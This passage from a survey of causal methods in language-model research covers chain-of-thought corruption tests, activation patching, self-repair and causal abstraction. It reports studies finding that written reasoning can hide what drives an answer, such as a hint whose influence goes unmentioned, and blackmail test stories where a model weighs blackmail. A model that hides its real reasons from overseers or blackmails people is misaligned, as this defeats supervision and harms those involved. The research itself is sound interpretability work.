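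None of the methods requires the network to represent causes in the world, and they would also work on an untrained network. The census experiment by Chatzi and colleagues shows only that the income the model writes depends on the word for sex earlier in the text. They interpret this as showing effects of sex on income in the model's picture of the world, but a network that had only learned which words tend to occur together could behave the same way. The methods also don't test whether a model answers causal questions correctly, because a program outside the network computes the counterfactual and nobody asks the model about it.

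Ravfogel and colleagues intervene inside the network by editing weights and steering activations. They measure only how the text changes, so their results show that those weights and activations affect the output, but not that a small causal graph describes the computation in between.

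## Experiments that change the written reasoning

The causal mask lets each token depend on every earlier token, but only an experiment can show which earlier tokens affect it. Suppose a model writes a page of calculations and then an answer. The model may have used the calculations, or it may have worked out the answer directly from the question and would have given the same answer whatever the page contained. The text is the same in both cases, so researchers change the page and let the model continue to see whether the answer changes.

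Many recent models write out their reasoning before an answer, and this text, called a chain of thought, is easy to edit. The tests also have a practical purpose, because developers hope to supervise models by reading their reasoning, which helps little if the answer does not depend on it.

### Four graphs over instruction, reasoning and answer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, describe a model's work with three variables: the instruction, the reasoning and the answer. They test which arrows lead to the answer, which leaves four possible graphs:

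- Chain: the instruction affects the reasoning, and the reasoning affects the answer.
- Common cause: the instruction affects both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning does not affect the answer.
- Full connection: the instruction affects the reasoning, and both affect the answer.
- Isolation: neither the instruction nor the reasoning affects the answer.

Bao and colleagues regard the chain as ideal. Under a common cause, the reasoning is more like an explanation of an answer the model would have given anyway.

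The researchers keep the question the same in every test and change only the wording around it, or add a misleading hint such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer. An arrow from instruction to answer therefore means that something irrelevant affects the answer. If there is no such arrow, the network may still be using the question directly, and under isolation it must be doing so unless it is guessing.

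### Measuring an average effect

To test the arrow from reasoning to answer, Bao and colleagues keep the instruction fixed and corrupt the reasoning. In mathematical problems they replace numbers with random ones, and in logic problems they negate the last third of the statements. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the average change in the outcome:

ATE = E[Y | do(X = corrupted reasoning)] − E[Y]

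E stands for the average. Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the ATE is the change in accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems, and on adding long numbers.

| Task | Own reasoning | Corrupted reasoning | Own reasoning, misleading hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 0.742 | 0.018 | 0.746 |
| Addition | 0.782 | 0.764 | 0.228 |

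For the word problems, corrupting the reasoning has an average treatment effect (ATE) of 0.018 − 0.742 = −0.724, while the hint has an ATE of 0.004, so the causal graph is a chain. For addition, corrupting the reasoning has an ATE of −0.018 and the hint has an ATE of −0.554. The hint made most of the addition answers wrong even though the reasoning above them was unchanged, which suggests that the reasoning and the answer have a common cause. In the same task, about 65% of the chains of thought with a mistake still led to a correct answer.

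Small differences can arise by chance, so Bao and colleagues compare how many answers went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right, and draw an arrow only if the imbalance is statistically significant. They tested four models on six tasks. Of the 24 combinations of model and task, 10 were full connections, 5 common causes, 5 isolations and only 4 chains. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had two chains each.

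### Ordinary and reasoning-trained models

Developers have since trained newer models specifically to reason at length. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared five of these reasoning-trained models with five ordinary ones on arithmetic, mathematics problems and logic puzzles. Reasoning-trained models write a long "thinking" passage, then a shorter explanation, then the answer, so the researchers treated the thinking as a fourth variable. They replaced either the thinking or the explanation with a randomized version, or added a misleading hint, and left the rest unchanged.

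Fu and colleagues divide each effect by the largest effect possible, because a model that starts at 90% accuracy can lose more than one that starts at 70%. DeepSeek-R1 multiplied three-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, which fell to 65.2% when they corrupted the explanation. The relative effect is (0.99 − 0.652) ÷ 0.99 = 34.1%. Corrupting the thinking lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, and corrupting the hint lowered it by 0.8. Neither drop was significant, so they classify this case as a chain. The explanation stays fixed when they corrupt the thinking, so the test measures only the thinking's direct effect. The thinking may still matter a great deal by shaping the explanation.

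Each group of models gave 30 combinations of model and task:

| Graph | Ordinary models | Reasoning-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 9 | 19 |
| Common cause | 6 | 1 |
| Full connection | 7 | 9 |
| Isolation | 8 | 1 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had chains on five of the six tasks. Their developers trained them at least partly by reinforcement learning, with automatic checks of the final answer. Three models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had chains on three tasks each, no more than the best ordinary model. Fu and colleagues conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning strengthens the causal structure of reasoning, while imitation does not.

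The paper's training experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that reinforcement learning made a small Qwen model harder to mislead on some tasks but not more dependent on its reasoning. After training, the number of tasks on which the model showed a causal chain rose from one to four out of six. The three new chains appeared because the hint no longer had a significant effect on those tasks. The average relative effect of the reasoning on the answer fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7%.

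The four labels also depend heavily on the significance test, so the sizes of the effects are more informative. A hint that lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in addition by 1.8% counts as an arrow, while corrupted reasoning that lowered GPT-4's accuracy on a logic task by 7.1% does not. The addition task had 500 questions and the logic task had 204, and small samples make real effects harder to detect. GPT-4's graph for the word problems was labelled a chain in the 2024 study and isolation in the 2025 one.

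### Edits with a predictable result

A drop in accuracy shows that an edit disturbed the model, but not that the model used the edited content. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) avoids this problem with a task in which every edit implies one particular answer. Four boxes contain the letters A to D, and the model tracks the letters through up to 24 swaps, writing out the contents of all the boxes after each swap.

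Suppose the boxes contain A, B, C, D, and the next instruction is to swap boxes 2 and 3. The result should be A, C, B, D. If Xin changes the written contents to B, A, C, D before the swap, a model that relies on them should get B, C, A, D. Xin counts a model as following the edit only if its remaining steps and its final answer all match the altered contents.

Larger models followed the edits more often. In the Qwen3 family, the rate rose from 16–18% at 0.6 billion weights to 97–100% at 14 billion. It rose from 27% to 98% in Gemma 3 (1 to 12 billion) and from 7% to 73% in Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion). Small models often lose track of the boxes, so they can fail to follow an edit without ignoring it. But even when its own steps had been correct before the edit, the smallest Qwen3 followed the edit only 39–44% of the time. Models returned to the true contents at most 6% of the time.

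Xin also asked the models to answer without written steps. With four or more swaps, the capable models averaged 4.1%, about the same as the 4.2% expected from guessing randomly among the 24 possible arrangements. These models therefore needed the written steps, which explains why editing the steps had such a strong effect. A model large enough to track the swaps internally might behave differently.

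Post-training made little difference here. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion weights followed edits at similar rates with and without post-training, differing by no more than 3 points on problems where the earlier steps were correct. This may not conflict with Fu and colleagues' finding that training is important, because Xin switched off the models' thinking mode and chose a task they could solve only through their written reasoning. Training may matter more when a model can either use its reasoning or bypass it.

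### When the answer stays the same

On most tasks a model can reach the answer in other ways, so it is hard to interpret an edit to the written reasoning that leaves the answer unchanged. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, asked 12 models to fill in a checklist, query or calculation that fully determines the answer, and then edited what the models had written. In one task, the model reads a short program, writes down the value of each variable step by step, and predicts the output. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an output that matched its own steps 74% of the time but matched the edited steps only 17% of the time. It still had the program, so it could work out the output again. In a chemistry task, where the model needed the checklist to add up a grade, its answers matched the checklist 83% of the time both before and after the edit.

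A model can also recover after its written reasoning is disrupted. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine reasoning-trained models by disrupting their reasoning with false facts, random characters, Wikipedia paragraphs and other changes. The models usually recovered and gave the right answer. They often wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", and some disruptions more than tripled the length of the reasoning. The disruptions changed the text that followed, but a test that records only the final answer would not detect this.

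How often an error in the reasoning changes the answer depends on how hard the task is for the model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) took questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The answer became wrong in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). Jia and Mu also tried to separate cases where the model silently bypassed the error from cases where it explicitly corrected it. That division is much less reliable, because the share of still-correct answers counted as silent bypassing ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the instructions given to the model that judged them.

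Redundancy can also hide an effect. If it rained and the sprinkler ran, preventing only one would leave the ground wet, but preventing both would not. Written reasoning steps can be redundant in the same way. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. On GSM8K, a deletion changed the answer 87.5% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini, but only 8.8% for GPT-5.4, 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.4% for Kimi-K2.5. Yet Kimi-K2.5 scored 96% with reasoning and 2% without it. If those scores are right, Kimi-K2.5 needed its reasoning as a whole, even though deleting a single sentence rarely changed its answer.

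The scores without reasoning are suspicious, however. Kimi-K2.5 scored 3% on a task with only two possible answers, where guessing would score about 50%. A score that low suggests that the model often gave no usable answer, even though Basu and Chakraborty concluded that the answer format was not to blame. They had compared three versions of the prompt for a direct answer, two of them with stricter instructions about format.

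Tests that locate the important steps in the reasoning have the same ambiguity. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that steps in roughly the last 15–30% of a chain of thought had a negligible or harmful influence. It notes that a step may have little influence because the model ignores it or because the earlier steps were already enough to reach the answer.

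### When the answer changes for another reason

An edit can also change the answer without showing that the model follows the reasoning. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models finished GSM8K solutions that end with a line stating the answer. He varied the reasoning and the last line separately. Qwen 2.5 3B answered correctly at these rates:

| | Correct last line | Wrong last line |
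|---|---|---|
| **Correct reasoning** | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| **Wrong reasoning** | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The last line mattered far more than the rest of a solution. Corrupting the final third of a solution lowered accuracy by 76 points with that line present, but by only 4 points after Garcia removed it. The effect shrinks in larger models, and a model with 32 billion parameters followed a wrong last line only 1% of the time. Some of the large effect in the 2024 study may have the same cause. Replacing the numbers in a chain of thought also replaces the final result if the chain states it, and the model may copy the altered result.

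Style can matter as well as content. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the reasoning without changing its meaning, accuracy fell.

An edited passage may also be one that the model would almost never write, although its effect is the same as if the model had written it after the same text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into a model's reasoning in stories where it considers blackmailing someone. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other chains of thought had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. When they instead resampled the model's own next sentence until it expressed the desired thought, the effects were much larger, and some insertions eliminated the blackmail. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the thought, because a sentence the model generates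 itself may differ in other ways, for example by including a change of plan.

If researchers delete a sentence, the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. Removing statements about the model's own survival this way had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail, while removing plans had a larger effect.

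Editing the text of a reasoning step can give a different result from editing the same step inside the network. In a lookup task in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026), the answer changed as predicted in 88.2% of cases after text edits and in 76.9% after activation replacements.

### Dependence on text and causes in the world

If the answer changes as predicted and these alternative explanations are ruled out, the edited passage is a cause of the answer in the generating process. Xin's results are the clearest example. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed graph, an SCM whose variables are the parts of a single chain of thought, and estimates how much each part affects the probability of the output.

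Written reasoning can affect a model's answer without revealing what influenced the reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a wrong answer. They selected reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the hint, and pasted it after the same question with the hint removed. The more of the reasoning they pasted, the more often the model gave the professor's answer. The hint had affected the answer through the reasoning, as in a chain, but nobody could have learned about the hint by reading that reasoning. The hint tests of Fu and colleagues cannot detect influence through the reasoning because they keep the reasoning fixed.

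The variables in all these graphs are pieces of text, not the things the text describes. Suppose somebody switches the sprinkler off, and a model writes that the probability of clouds is 0.5, so the ground is wet with probability 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.27. An experimenter changes 0.5 to 0.75, the probability of clouds when someone only *sees* that the sprinkler is off. If the model then answers 0.405, its answer depends on the written number, but a network that could only multiply would pass the same test. A model that represents switching off a sprinkler as having no effect on the sky might correct the number and answer 0.27, and the test would count this as weaker dependence on its written reasoning.

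## Experiments that change the network's activations

Editing a model's written reasoning can show that the answer depends on a particular number, but not how the network gets from that number to the answer. To study how it does, researchers change the network's activations while it runs. These experiments treat the computation as a causal graph, and a skeptic might object that a model's internal mechanisms are not causal graphs.

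### A causal graph of activations

A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input tokens to the scores for the next token. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the forward pass of a small network as three equations:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

Here X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two layers, and Y is the output. Each equation computes a variable from its direct causes, as the sprinkler's equations do, so the equations form a structural causal model (SCM). Like the sprinkler's noise terms, the input is an exogenous variable, meaning its value comes from outside the model. It determines every activation and the output. Setting one activation in H₂ to zero is an intervention.

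McGrath and colleagues described transformers as causal graphs in 2023, with arrows running from each activation to those computed from it. A transformer computes each activation from the results of earlier steps and, because of the causal mask, only from the same position in the text or earlier ones. The arrows therefore never form a loop, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph, the standard kind in causal inference.

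So the objection is wrong if it means that the network has no causal graph. Researchers know this graph far better than most other causal graphs. An economist who studies wages has to infer the graph from incomplete data and can rarely intervene. McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers know every equation in a network, can read every variable and can intervene as often as they like.

The objection is right that the graph's variables are activations, not rain or wages. An untrained network has the same graph, with random weights in its equations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, such as a pattern of activations, from its content, such as rain. The graph's arrows connect vehicles, and they need not match the causal relations among the contents. When a model reads "the ground is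 wet" and infers that it rained, the arrow may run from an activation that represents wet ground to one that represents rain, even though it was the rain that made the ground wet.

### Copying activations between runs

To find out which activations matter for a behavior, researchers often copy an activation from one run into another, a method called activation patching. For example, the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". If Mary gives the drink instead, the right continuation is "John". A researcher runs both prompts, saves an activation from the first run and inserts it at the same place in the second. The network then recomputes everything that depends on it.

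Researchers usually measure the result as a change in the gap between two scores, here the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Suppose the gap is 3 in the first run, −3 in the second, and 1.5 in the second run after patching. The patch restored (1.5 + 3) ÷ (3 + 3) = 75% of the difference between the runs.

A change to an activation can reach the output by several routes. McGrath and colleagues use three measures from causal inference to separate them:

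- Total effect: change the activation and let everything downstream respond.
- Direct effect: change the activation but hold everything else at its original value.
- Indirect effect: leave the activation alone, but give everything downstream the values it would have had after the change.

In a transformer, only activations at the last position can have a direct effect on the next token, because all others work through attention.

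The three measures can disagree sharply. McGrath and colleagues give a toy network with the output y = x + f. Normally, x equals the input and f, a backup, is 0. If x differs from the input, f takes the value of the input. The table shows what happens when a researcher tests the effect of setting x to 0 with an input of 5.

| | x | f | y | Effect on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 5 | 0 | 5 | |
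| Total effect | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Direct effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Indirect effect | 5 | 5 | 10 | +5 |

Someone who measured only the total effect would conclude that x does nothing, although it supplies the whole output in an ordinary run.

### Self-repair

Language models contain backups of this kind. McGrath and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more. Some of the small two-layer networks near the end, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

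McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. An earlier explanation was dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of the network, but this model was trained without it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found self-repair on general text, in many attention heads in later layers, though the repair was incomplete.

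Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output. Removing these heads reduces the right name's lead over the other name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three together with the eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

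Gong and colleagues also prove that if researchers test components only one at a time in the intact network, a backup that is completely inactive there can look the same as an irrelevant component. Their method measures how much a head's effect grows after the main heads are removed. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did about as much damage, so the result depended on removing the main heads in particular.

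The causal graph includes the backups and their equations, so self-repair doesn't count against it. But because of self-repair, a small total effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. The same is true of redundant steps in written reasoning.

### Matching a network to a simpler model

Knowing which activations matter is still not knowing what they compute. Researchers therefore propose a small causal model with a few understandable variables and test whether it is a causal abstraction of the network. This requires a map from the network's activations to the small model's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as an equation, which in words is:

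translation of (the network's state after intervention i) = the small model's state after (translation of i)

Researchers can intervene on the network and translate the result into the small model's variables, or translate the intervention and carry it out in the small model. If the small model is a causal abstraction of the network, both methods give the same result.

The usual test is an interchange intervention, in which researchers run the network on one input (the source) and copy an activation from that run into a run on another input (the base). Geiger and colleagues note that this is the same operation as activation patching. In an interchange intervention, however, researchers use the small model to predict what the output should be.

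A network that always adds three numbers, a, b and c, correctly might compute a + b first and then add c, or it might start with b + c. Its ordinary outputs are the same either way. An experimenter could run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), whose sum is 6, and replace one unit's activation with its activation from a run on a source input, (4, 5, 9), whose sum is 18.

- If the unit holds a + b, it brings 4 + 5 = 9 into the base run. The network adds the base's c and should output 9 + 3 = 12.
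- If the unit holds b + c, it brings 5 + 9 = 14. The network adds the base's a and should output 1 + 14 = 15.

An output of 12 from one swap doesn't establish that the unit holds a + b, because the output would also be 12 if the unit held only c (1 + 2 + 9 = 12). With a second source, (4, 7, 9), the output should be 14 if the unit holds a + b and 12 if it holds c. An output of 6 would mean that the unit had no effect on the answer, or that another part of the network compensated. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

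*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in the network each variable is. A stricter relation, constructive abstraction, locates each variable by assigning it a separate group of activations. Geiger and colleagues describe a hand-built network that checks whether two numbers are equal. One unit holds the first number minus the second, or 0 if the result is negative, and another holds the second minus the first, under the same rule. The numbers are equal exactly when the two units hold the same value, so the variable "equal" corresponds to the pair of units, not to either one alone.

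Trained networks rarely keep a quantity like a + b in a single unit. Suppose one unit holds a + b + c and another holds a + b − c. Their average is a + b, and half their difference is c. To change only a + b, researchers replace the average in the base run with the average from the source run and keep the difference. If the two units hold 6 and 0 in the base run and 18 and 0 in the source run, the average rises from 3 to 9 while half the difference stays at 3. The units now hold 12 and 6. If the first unit is the output, the network gives 12, which matches the predicted sum of 9 for a + b and 3 for c.

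Distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger and others developed, learns such combinations from examples. It usually considers only rotations of the axes along which researchers measure the activations. In one case that Geiger and colleagues report, a network had learned to decide, given two pairs of objects, whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The expected algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. No grouping of the network's units fitted this algorithm, but a rotation did.

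The variables in these examples are sums and comparisons. To support the claim that a network holds an internal causal model, researchers would have to match activations to variables such as rain and wet ground, as in work that decodes and overwrites an SCM in a small transformer. Geiger and colleagues hold that part of a network represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. Interchange interventions mainly test whether the network uses the information.

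### The non-linear representation dilemma

A rotation is a simple map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require simple maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the definition becomes trivial if any map will do. Some map then makes any algorithm for a task an abstraction of any network that solves the task, given five assumptions:

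- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- In every layer, different inputs always give different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough activations, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Since the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can carry out the algorithm itself by recovering the whole input, calculating what the algorithm would output after a swap, and setting the activations so that the network gives that output. In a network that adds three numbers, one such map could make it look as if the network computes a + b, and another could make it look as if it computes b + c, whatever the network really computes.

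Sutter and colleagues then tried this on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. The maps were reversible neural networks of up to eight layers. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even when the language model had random weights and could not do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes the network solves the task.

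Linear maps gave more believable results. In the largest model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned. This suggests that linear maps reflect what the model has learned, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. They call the problem a dilemma because researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in some other way, while those who allow every map will find whatever they look for.

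Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on a loose definition of running a program, ordinary physical objects run almost any program. Geiger and colleagues see the new theorem as a stronger version of that argument, because it holds even when interventions on the algorithm and the network must have matching effects. They reply that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps between the two are allowed. They accept even matches that rely on strange maps as implementations in a minimal sense, because such maps give researchers control of the network in principle. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behavior.

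They hold that good explanations predict what happens with new inputs. If a child decides whether pairs of shapes and faces match by checking each pair and comparing the results, the same method should work for arrows that point up or down. The maps for Pythia fail a test of this kind. They worked on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names not used in training. A map that depends on particular names has probably memorized facts about them, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles givers and receivers in general.

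The other obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. Later parts of a network can easily read information that earlier parts store linearly, so it is plausible that networks often store information this way. But not all networks do. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences and encoded each symbol's position in the size of the activations instead of their direction.

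### False matches from linear maps

Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) chose a rule that no competent model of English follows, in which a male subject takes "is" and a female subject takes "are". They searched a Pythia model with 1 billion weights for a variable that carries the subject's gender to the verb and found one. Swapping its value between sentences strongly changed the verb in the way the rule predicts.

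A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose one activation is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and nothing later in the network uses it. Another controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". It is −1 in both sentences because both subjects are singular. The two activations are (−1, −1) for the man, with an average of −1, and (1, −1) for the woman, with an average of 0. If we copy the woman's average into the man's run and keep the difference between his two activations at 0, both become 0. The activation that controls the verb has moved from −1 toward the plural, although neither sentence had a plural subject. A map that also stretches the activations can make it positive, which gives "are".

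Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that suitable linear maps can do this whenever both directions exist and the activations are far enough apart. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

The same thing happened with a plausible rule, carrying in addition. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits add up to more than 9, so a 1 carries over to the tens. In 18 + 11 = 29, nothing carries. If a model has a carry variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should turn 91 into 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but a search using rotations did not find a carry variable in it. A search using a slightly more flexible linear map did find one, and swapping its values mostly gave the predicted sums.

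The model does not seem to use this variable when it adds. Deleting the two dimensions that the map had found lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. Sutter and colleagues note that self-repair could hide a larger role, so the small drop is not conclusive. But they were also able to use the carry signal to shift sums by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense if the signal is part of ordinary addition.

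Their most useful check is to see where the activations from ordinary inputs lie. For real subject-verb agreement, sentences with plural subjects already have activations in the region that produces plural verbs. For the parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. High interchange accuracy is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful match, even with linear maps.

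A related difficulty is that several algorithms can fit one network and several networks can share one algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) therefore test whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying it. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behavior. If the two networks share an algorithm, each network's activations should resemble those of the other network's variants as closely as they resemble those of its own variants.

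The resulting score averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two on the task of completing sentences with the right name. This agrees with earlier studies that found different mechanisms in the two families. However, the method measures resemblance by how well a linear transformation turns one set of activations into the other, so it too relies on an assumption about how networks store information.

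### Where an interpretation holds

An interchange accuracy of 78% might mean that an interpretation is slightly unreliable for all inputs, or that it is perfect for some and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to distinguish these cases. They connect two inputs if swapping activations between them gives the predicted output in both directions. They then look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

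Li and colleagues illustrate the method with GPT-2 small, which they trained to evaluate the formula (A and B) or C. The model was right 99.7% of the time. They looked for an activation that holds the final answer and found a candidate in the seventh layer with an accuracy of about 0.78. The method split the inputs into those where "A and B" was false, so the answer was C, and those where "A and B" was true.

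The activation therefore seems to hold C rather than the whole answer. If A, B and C are each true half the time, a unit that held only C would pass the test for the whole answer in 81% of random swaps, because C often determines the answer. This is close to the observed figure.

The failures also show what the first hypothesis lacked. Li and colleagues added "A and B" as a variable and found it elsewhere in the network. They then repeated the procedure on an earlier, weaker match for that variable and found A. In this small task, they built up the full structure starting from a hypothesis that contained only the answer.

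One weakness of testing within groups is that high accuracy is easy to get in some of them. When "A and B" is true, the answer is true whatever C is, so the predicted output is the same for every swap within that group. High accuracy there is little evidence that an activation holds any particular information.

### How much a score can guarantee

Every interchange accuracy is also an estimate from a limited number of swaps. Asiaee defines the quantity behind it as an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated way of choosing interventions, and then calculates how far the estimate may be from it. If the number of tests, n, is fixed in advance, the error is at most

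√(log(2/δ) ÷ 2n)

with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, this is 0.043. A measured accuracy of 0.95 then supports a claim of at least 0.90, but not one of 0.94.

This formula fails if researchers keep checking the results and stop when they look good, because a lucky run will eventually turn up. Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, so researchers can stop whenever they like. In the simplest version, the error allowed after 1,000 swaps grows from 0.043 to 0.095. A version that accounts for how much the results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments. Researchers may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they give those results less weight in the average.

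In tests on networks that recognize handwritten digits and on GPT-2 small, the method certified some explanations as highly accurate. It also showed that the data did not support some apparent differences between competing methods.

The guarantee applies only to the chosen distribution of interventions. If each swap replaces each variable with probability 0.1, most of the small model's variables stay unchanged and the test is mild. The test is much harder with probability 0.5, and a certificate for the milder test is little evidence about the result of the harder one. The guarantee also covers only errors due to chance. The calculation takes the map as given, so a parasite feature with a high interchange accuracy could earn a certificate.

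### When a language model simulates something else

The same mathematics can relate a language model to a system outside it, using tokens instead of activations. Simmons (2025) applies it this way in *Heads or Tails*, hypothesizing that a language model simulates a system for a particular observer if the observer's causal model of that system is a causal abstraction of the language model. Simmons calls this causal abstractive simulation. The observer matters because they decide which prompts represent which situations and how to interpret the replies.

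Simmons uses a fair coin as an example. In the observer's causal model, the coin starts in a state that causes either heads or tails, each with probability 0.5, and then lands accordingly. The language model is again an SCM in which the prompt and the random draws determine the output. The observer chooses at random among three prompts, "flip a coin", "toss a coin" and "simulate a coin", and reads the output "Heads" as heads and "Tails" as tails. The simulation succeeds if the translated outputs have the same distribution as the coin in the observer's causal model.

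A model can fail to simulate a coin even if its probabilities are nearly right. Suppose it gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. Drawing tokens at random from these probabilities doesn't meet the exact standard, but it meets an approximate one that Simmons also defines. If the program always picks the most probable token instead, every toss comes up heads. The network is the same in both cases, so whether it simulates a coin depends partly on how the program picks tokens.

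Simmons leaves interventions out of the example to keep it short, which makes the test much easier to pass. In the observer's causal model, somebody could place the coin heads up by hand, and it would then be certain to show heads. But the observer uses the same three prompts for both starting states, so the language model would still output "Tails" about half the time. The observer would need another prompt, such as one that says how somebody placed the coin, and the model would have to respond to it correctly. Without that requirement, a random-number generator with two labels would meet the definition, because its outputs would only need to match the frequencies.

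## Whether text can teach causes, and what correct answers show

Language models learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote. Judea Pearl long argued that such learning could not answer questions about interventions or counterfactuals, and a theorem seemed to support him. Language models now answer many of these questions correctly. The source of their answers matters because a recited fact can look the same as a worked-out conclusion.

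### The causal hierarchy theorem

Two structural causal models (SCMs) can agree on every probability at one of Pearl's levels and disagree at the next one up. The higher level "collapses" into the lower one if every SCM that matches the true one at the lower level also matches it at the higher level. Anyone with enough lower-level data could then answer the higher-level questions. The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues states that if an SCM is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that its levels collapse is zero.

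The construction in their proof for the two lowest levels also works for the sprinkler. Suppose a second SCM has no arrows among the clouds, the rain, the sprinkler and the ground, and one hidden draw each morning fixes all four. If the draw produces every combination as often as the original SCM does, nobody could use weather records to tell the two SCMs apart. In both, the ground is wet on 60.3% of all days and on 40.5% of days when the sprinkler is off. But switching the sprinkler off lowers the probability of wet ground to 27% in the original SCM and leaves it at 60.3% in the second, where the sprinkler has no effect on anything.

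In special cases, knowing the effects of interventions is enough to answer counterfactual questions. For example, if a coin flip sets X, and Y always copies X, then experiments can settle every counterfactual about the two. Beckers's result about prompts describes another such case.

The theorem limits what data can establish without assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that it does not rule out causal inference, because much of their field studies which assumptions make up for the missing data. Bareinboim (2025) describes an inference engine that takes a query, data, and a model that encodes assumptions, usually as a causal graph. With the sprinkler's graph, weather records are enough to calculate 0.27. So the dispute about language models is partly about whether text can supply the assumptions as well as the data.

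### Pearl's argument and his change of view

Pearl's article *The seven tools of causal inference with reflections on machine learning* (2018) presents seven tasks that SCMs can handle and that he considered out of reach for systems that learn only associations. He mentions that such learning has been called "function-fitting", because training adjusts a complicated function until it fits the data.

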